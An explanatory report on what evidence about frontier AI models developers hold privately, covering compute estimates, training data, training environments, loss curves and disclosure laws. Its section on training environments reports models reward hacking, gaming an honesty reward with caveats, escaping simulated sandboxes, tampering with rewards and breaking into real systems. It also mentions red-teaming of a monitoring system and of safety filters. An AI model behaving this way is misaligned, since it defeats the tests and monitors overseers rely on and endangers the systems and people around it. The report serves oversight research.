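# What Only AI Developers Can See: Evidence on Frontier AI Held Privately by the Companies That Build It

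## Where evidence about a frontier model arises and who can see it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models are general-purpose, so a single system can write prose and software, work through mathematics problems and operate other programs for a user. Governments, scientists and journalists want to know what these models can do and what harm they could cause. Most of the direct evidence arises inside the companies as they build and sell the models. The companies publish some of it, share more with people who have signed a confidentiality agreement or who work for a regulator, and keep the rest private.

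Outsiders cannot produce the evidence themselves, largely because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with training costs growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A university that doubts a developer's claim cannot train its own copy of the model to check it. Its researchers have to work as public assessors, who judge AI capabilities or risks from published evidence alone. Bengio and colleagues were in much the same position. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on their drafts, but the analysis rests on evidence published before December 2025.

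### The records a model leaves behind

Development starts when staff gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. The record of this stage lists the sources and the filters staff applied.

In pretraining, the developer feeds this material to the model and has it predict what comes next, such as the next word of a sentence. An algorithm uses the model's errors to adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network, so that later predictions improve. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It leaves a count of the arithmetic operations spent (the training compute), a curve of how fast the errors fell, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from different points in training. Engineers save checkpoints to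 avoid losing weeks of work in a crash, but a checkpoint is also evidence, because anyone who holds it can test it later, even with tests devised after it was saved.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be an automatic check on the answer. This stage leaves developers with the tasks, the scores and transcripts of the attempts. The transcripts include the raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model writes while reasoning, which users usually see only as a summary or not at all. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the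 results satisfy them, which produces a series of slightly different models, most of which outsiders never see.

Safeguards are measures that limit what a model will do for its users. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and place controls on user accounts. A version without some or all of these measures is called a pre-mitigation model. Testing a pre-mitigation model comes closer to measuring what the model can do than testing the released version, which measures what customers can get it to do.

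Staff often use a model inside the company before customers receive it, which leaves logs of the tasks they set, the code the model wrote and whatever went wrong. Safety testing during the same period produces scores, transcripts and notes on elicitation, the testers' efforts to get the model's best performance. A low score is hard to interpret without the elicitation notes, since the model may have been weak or the testers may have given up early. The developer uses this material to write a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

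The last and largest stream of records begins at release, when the company starts collecting telemetry (data its product gathers automatically during use), complaints, reports of harm and the histories of accounts it has banned. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers' limited access to such interaction data hinders independent study of how chatbots affect their users. The stages overlap, and a developer may be monitoring one version of a model while still training the next.

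### Four circles of visibility

The company's own staff are closest to the evidence, but an engineer who runs training jobs may never see the misuse logs. Outsiders are also uncertain how many staff have access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask developers to state roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are and what restrictions apply.

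Evaluators who work under a confidentiality agreement are the second group with access to this evidence. They include research organisations such as METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the two government institutes non-public versions of their safety filters. The institutes' testers found ways round the protections, and the companies then closed the gaps. Such access can be very deep, but the developer decides who gets it and on what terms.

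The third circle, regulators who receive private reports, is recent. California created its version with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits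 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The Act exempts these summaries from California's Public Records Act and directs the Office to restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know. Cal OES's filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a secure portal but displays no filings. From 2027 the Office must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report on safety incidents, anonymised and aggregated, but the Act does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries. Evidence can also reach the state through employees. The Act protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Other employees with the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower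 law.

Europe asks for more detail in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET points out, but a company that signs it must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The company can have a short extension if it has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. The report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also include every evaluation result relevant to understanding those risks, at least five random samples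 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited.

A company can redact its Model Report only on the basis of national security law. The full text need not become public, though, because the AI Office must handle what it receives under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and the Code lets a company deliver its report through a secure channel instead of a public link. The underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) put the start of the Commission's enforcement a year later. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public. Two companies could therefore meet the same duty with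 reports of very different depth.

Everyone else is in the fourth circle and depends on system cards, research papers, company announcements and occasional leaks. SB 53 makes some of this material compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and when it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only internally can appear in a confidential summary to the state without ever requiring its own public report.

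Outside groups with more access in one respect may have less in another. The METR tester in Charnock's account worked directly on a monitoring system that a regulator would know, at best, from a written description. The AI Office can receive Model Reports from several competing companies and compare them, which an evaluator under contract to one developer usually cannot do. No outside body sees everything, and an international scientific panel may see only public information.

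### What the International AI Safety Report finds missing

Bengio and colleagues discuss this imbalance under "information asymmetries", one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, much of which they do not disclose.

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose their training data, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. They also want the information for safety reasons. Experiments have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot learn what a model was trained on lacks one of the better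 clues to what it might produce.

They also state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. They do not measure the gap, but they give one example. In July 2025, an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The public knew of that model because OpenAI chose to announce the result. Otherwise, a public assessor would have had only the released models to go on.

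### Four reasons why a fact may be missing

People with the least access to a model mostly can't tell why a fact about it is missing, though the remedy depends on the reason. In the simplest case, the developer has the fact and withholds it, as usually happens with the composition of the training data. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing and roughly what kind of information it is.

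Other facts come out late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, although it had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its summaries no later than the release, so the same delay today would break the law for any model above the 10^26 threshold. It is often hard for outsiders to establish whether a model is above that threshold. The Legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when recommending changes to the definitions.

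A third kind of fact is missing because nobody recorded it. The European Code's passage on serious incidents explains that relevant information is often dispersed, and may have been lost, overwritten or fragmented by the time a company learns of an incident. Evidence about a checkpoint can also be lost if engineers delete the checkpoint before anyone tests it. A legal power to demand documents does not help in these cases, so the Code asks companies to start keeping track of relevant information before anything goes wrong.

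Finally, the developer may not know either. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a gap in scientific understanding, separate from information asymmetries. Developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output, and experiments have shown models performing worse in evaluations than in other settings. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's definition of "high risk", and who added, "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." In such a case, full disclosure would usefully show the public that the company is uncertain, but only better tests would answer the question.

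Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which of the four they are dealing with. For example, Transformer reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company withheld results or had run few tests.

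## Training compute, training data and training environments

A company that has trained a model can look up how many chips it used, for how many days, and how close they came to their top speed. It can use its logs to total the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. It also has records of the training data's sources, proportions and filters, and of the environments, which are the tasks the model practised on, each with its own tools and scoring rule. For the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights and training details private, outsiders can often estimate the compute to within a factor of three or ten. They know much less about the data, and almost all they know about the environments comes from what the developer chooses to describe.

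### Estimating the compute of a run

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a training run never reaches the peak speed in the manufacturer's documentation. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. *Estimation*, the methods guide to the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

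Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 35% utilisation, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H800. Over 7.776 million seconds, the run uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 operations, or about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider who knows the number and type of chips but has to guess the rest might allow for 25–45% utilisation and 60–120 days, which gives a range of 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26. That much uncertainty about the duration is realistic, since Epoch AI allowed for 90 to 165 days when it estimated the cost of one OpenAI run. If the outsider also can't tell whether half the cluster was used for something else, the low end drops to about 0.65 × 10^26, which is below California's 10^26 threshold.

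When a company publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, Epoch prefers to count the operations directly, because this avoids guessing utilisation. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations for each parameter, or weight, in the model, and the learning step takes about four more. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 400 billion parameters once on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's figure for Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model of about that size, is 3.8 × 10^25.

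Epoch AI has often had to estimate the training compute of closed models from their benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is public, fits a curve between compute and score on each benchmark, and uses the curves to find the compute that would explain the closed model's results. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It overestimated DeepSeek-v2's compute by a factor of more than four. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of recent models when it compares them with older ones, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute.

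### Epoch's published figures

Epoch attaches a confidence label to each record in its database. A "confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 31, each at 90% confidence. If a speculative estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be below 10^24 or above 6 × 10^26. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses slightly different labels, and for some models Epoch also gives a range.

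| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Label | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 (10th to 90th percentile) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
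| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | – |
| o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure, probably above 10^25 | Speculative | – |

The evidence behind Epoch's compute estimates varies considerably in quality. Epoch based its GPT-4 figure on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure on Anthropic's comments about cost. In one such comment, which Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

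The list stops around the middle of 2025. Epoch AI has kept publishing since then, and in November 2026 it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on its own work tasks. But the ten newest items in Epoch's *Our latest work*, which run to December 3, 2026, include no estimate of the training compute of any closed 2026 model. They cover chip shipments, data centres and company spending, which are easier to see from outside.

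Company-wide compute totals reveal little about any single training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers combined. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a firmer figure, a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* attributes at least $5.93 billion of that to training, research and internal use together, and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

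*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produce released models took up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If Anthropic's share fell in the same range, its final runs would have cost between roughly $570 million and $1.3 billion in those six months, and an outsider still would not know how many runs that covered.

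### Why total compute has become a weaker guide

Until around September 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so nearly all of a model's training compute was pretraining. That changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, because the data were limited and the reduction varies by benchmark.

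Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while beating it at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that followed this pattern would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. Epoch's explanation is that applying new training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI more time and experiments than competition allowed. OpenAI has not published the compute totals, so Epoch is inferring from outside the company. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the whole development of GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than that of GPT-4.5.

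A public assessor who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict unseen text support the same conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

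Reasoning also shifts some computation from training to use. A model that fails a problem when it has to answer at once may solve it after writing 50,000 words of working, even though its training compute has not changed. Epoch gives this as its reason for not estimating the training compute of o1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their benchmark scores.

Growth in reinforcement learning also makes the formula less reliable. Much of the work consists of generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. For final runs, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% in pretraining. For reinforcement learning they assume 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. If the developer in the 100,000-chip example spent 45 of the 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would fall from 2.7 × 10^26 to about 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP, and an outsider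 who assumed 35% throughout would be more than 50% too high. The error in the total matters less than the missing information about how the developer divided its effort between the two stages, because two companies can report the same total for models that behave very differently.

The developer may be no better placed than anyone else to say what a model's total training compute should include, because nobody has settled the question. For example, Epoch asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it.

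### What an undisclosed data mixture hides

Developers train on different mixtures of data, as OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges, so when two models differ, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from the mixture.

The most familiar question about training data is whether the model saw the test questions. Benchmarks and their answers circulate online, and a developer that gathers text from across the internet will pick some of them up unless it screens them out. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model could solve half of them unaided. If its training text included 100 of the questions with their answers, half of which it could already solve, and it remembers them all, its score rises from 50% to 60% with no gain in ability. The developer can search its data for the wording of a question, although it may miss paraphrases and translations. An outsider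 can write new questions and look for a drop in the score, but a drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Mythos Preview model includes sections on training-data monitoring and the risks of contamination, so a developer can evidently publish something on the subject without releasing the data.

The second question is whether the developer filtered hazardous material out of the training data, and how strictly. Bengio and colleagues noted that filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so the answer affects how to interpret a refusal. Two models may both decline to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible. If one was trained on filtered data, a user who gets past its refusals may find little there. The other may have been trained on all the relevant papers and then taught in post-training to decline. Customers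 would see the same refusal from both, but the unfiltered model would be much more dangerous if someone stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards. An assessor would also need to know which tools a model has, because a model with a search tool can look up what was filtered out of its training data.

The third is text that other models wrote. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on its outputs. They also mention Andon Labs' finding that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give it little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-generated text on the web. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers can get better results than its own compute would predict. Its compute total then understates what went into the model, and an outsider who infers compute from benchmark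 scores will overestimate how much the company used.

### Training environments

A coding environment might consist of a faulty program, a simulated computer and a set of tests, with a reward if the tests pass. If the model can edit the tests, it can collect the reward without repairing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. A badly built environment can therefore teach a model to cheat, and the model may then cheat on other tasks where cheating does harm.

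Outsiders know something about how often this happens because Anthropic has described part of its own record. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) reports that in February staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had carried the habit over from other environments that did. It was also piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the environments.

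The reason for the caveats is a good example of something that would not be apparent from a finished model. Users who saw them in a released product might well have taken them for conscientiousness. Only someone who could watch the reward rise as the caveats multiplied would know that they served to increase it.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

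That figure counts environments, and a single environment can supply a large or tiny share of a model's training. It also combines tasks that rewarded cheating with tasks that didn't work, and Anthropic gives neither the number of environments nor the split between the two. The figure probably understates the number of flaws. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and it accepts that its monitors miss others entirely.

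Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and that there was at least one earlier, independent incident. An outside evaluator may read a model's reasoning to check whether the model is cheating, but the reliability of that evidence depends partly on the training history, which the evaluator can't recover from the text.

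To find out how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one comparable to its Opus models on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations that drew on real security incidents, with another AI model simulating the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated company infrastructure. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

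This is fairly strong evidence that bad environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about how much they caused in the models Anthropic sells, whose training mixed flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws contributed to the incidents it reported in July, in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It doesn't claim to know how much they contributed, and it says that cheating in training is not the only cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pointed to its reinforcement-learning environments as a source of its agents' misconduct. Both companies have an interest in blaming something they can fix, though at least an experiment supports Anthropic's explanation.

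The experiment's simulations separated the mistrained model from the others, which also supports an argument for testing finished models without examining the training record. But Anthropic knew what to look for, because it had the list of exploitable environments and built its scenarios from past incidents. Earlier, it had failed to detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training, even though it had the model, the environments and the transcripts.

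A developer can also hold training records without having read them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, for signs that models had reached the internet. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. An assessor who asked for every record would also have too much to read, with fewer staff. A short table would be more useful if it gave the number of training environments, the share of training that came from flagged environments, what was wrong with each of those, and which flags a reviewer overruled.

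## Internal forecasts and planned training runs

Before a developer commits months of computing to a new model, its staff estimate how good the model will be. A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so they must choose the model's size, the quantity of text and the number of chips in advance. They can usually predict fairly well how accurately the model will guess the next token, but they are much less sure what it will be able to do.

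### From small runs to a predicted loss

The team first trains a series of small models at a fraction of the final model's cost and measures each one's loss, its average error in predicting text it has not seen. It then fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size of the model it plans to build. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that this works because loss depends smoothly on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the compute, and the relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude.

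A common form of the curve is

loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The team estimates the floor, a and b from its small runs. Suppose it trains three models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations and gets losses of 1.30, 1.10 and 0.95. A curve with a floor of 0.50 passes through all three points, because the distance to the floor shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. This curve predicts a loss of 0.75 for a run of 10^26 operations. But a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no floor, comes within 0.01 of the same three points and predicts 0.69. Training a fourth model with 10^25 operations would help the team choose between the two, using a tenth of the compute of the final run.

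An outsider who knew the exact compute of the final run would still not know the scaling curve, which depends on the developer's data and model design and changes whenever either improves.

Staff predict a model's abilities from loss by looking at what earlier models could do at each loss and guessing what the next one will add. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is referring to overall strength, and particular skills are harder to predict.

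### Plans that reach the public late

Besides the curve, a company keeps private the size and start date of its next run, the compute it has set aside and what its staff expect. METR saw some of this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, while assessing how far AI speeds up the company's research. According to METR's report, which uncutnews reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the evidence included pretraining metrics, the training compute in each area and forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

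President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies that were developing or intended to develop the most powerful models to report ongoing and planned training activities to the federal government. It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Code has a narrower requirement that signatories send the AI Office a six-month development outline in confidence.

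Reporting planned runs makes sense if the size of a run predicts how capable the resulting model will be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that governments were relying on this assumption just as companies were turning to models that reason at the moment of use, and that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The slowdown in pretraining proved temporary.

The public sometimes learns of a planned run because the company has changed the plan. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and its alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the November date or will see the day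 training starts. It does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Still, investors could not work out a schedule from the prospectus, which, according to thezvi, also stated that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

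### OpenAI's published series

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models (models that have only been pretrained) going back to GPT-3.5. These are some of the numbers that such forecasts rely on. Developers normally treat them as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on base-model loss and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in monitoring their models.

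The measure is log-perplexity. The developer takes text that it kept out of training, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

An online note, *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, uses a three-word example. If a model assigns the correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is 1.169. Raising e to the power −1.169 gives 0.31, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Perplexity is the inverse, about 3.2, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely words.

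The table below applies the same conversion to OpenAI's models. The more precise losses and the scores in the last column come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' charts. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI |
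|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |
| Next window Pachocki expects to matter | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | – |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. If OpenAI used base 2, GPT-3.5 would be at 50%, GPT-4 at 53%, a model at 0.76 at 59%, and the next window at about 62%. Either way, individual predictions vary widely around the typical figure. A model may give a closing bracket a probability near 100% and the name a programmer chooses for the next variable a very low one.

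Pachocki links points on this scale to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

### What the series leaves out

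The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress. A developer that added more code to its training data would probably do better on such a test without improving as much in other subjects. Pachocki similarly says that, because of their training data, GPT-2 and GPT-3's skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability.

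The score also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 225. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If another tokenizer cuts it into 240 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.94, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If it doesn't, the change of tokenizer could explain some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

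Scores from different companies are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its strongest internal model, according to 机器之心, while OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.732, but this does not mean Anthropic is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI let it use the test set and the two companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies report the error per byte of text in future, which would remove the tokenizer problem, but they would still need a shared test set.

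The most serious omission is everything that happens after pretraining. In the table, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki also lists this omission among the measure's weaknesses.

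He also concedes that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 covers about 23% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.50, and about 38% if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a flattening loss curve could be misread as a slowdown.

If a score triggers limits, developers also have a reason to make it look worse. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a company could worsen its measured loss with little drawback, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. Later reinforcement learning could still bring the finished model to the same strength, and customers aren't paying for low pretraining loss. To make a model do badly on a capability index, a company would have to damage the product or lie. Anthropic has a commercial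 interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the argument holds regardless. Neither company has had to report loss under a binding limit yet, and PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no initial limit or date.

### What happened to the curve in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the OpenAI series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 4 to 10 times.

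The two rates give very different forecasts for Pachocki's next window. Starting from the unreleased November model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 to 0.68 in February or March 2027 at the new rate, but only between spring 2028 and spring 2029 at the old one. Outsiders could not have done even this rough calculation before the disclosure, and they still cannot check it against OpenAI's own schedule. The series gives the loss for each model but not the compute used, so it does not reveal the scaling curve.

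The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small. A change in the data mixture or the tokenizer might also bend the line. The best evidence against a pure artifact is that Anthropic's losses, on different data, also began to fall faster. Based on figures in 机器之心, they fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025 and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, or 2.4 times as fast, though this comparison uses only a few end points. Pretraining probably sped up in 2026, but the sevenfold figure may be specific to OpenAI.

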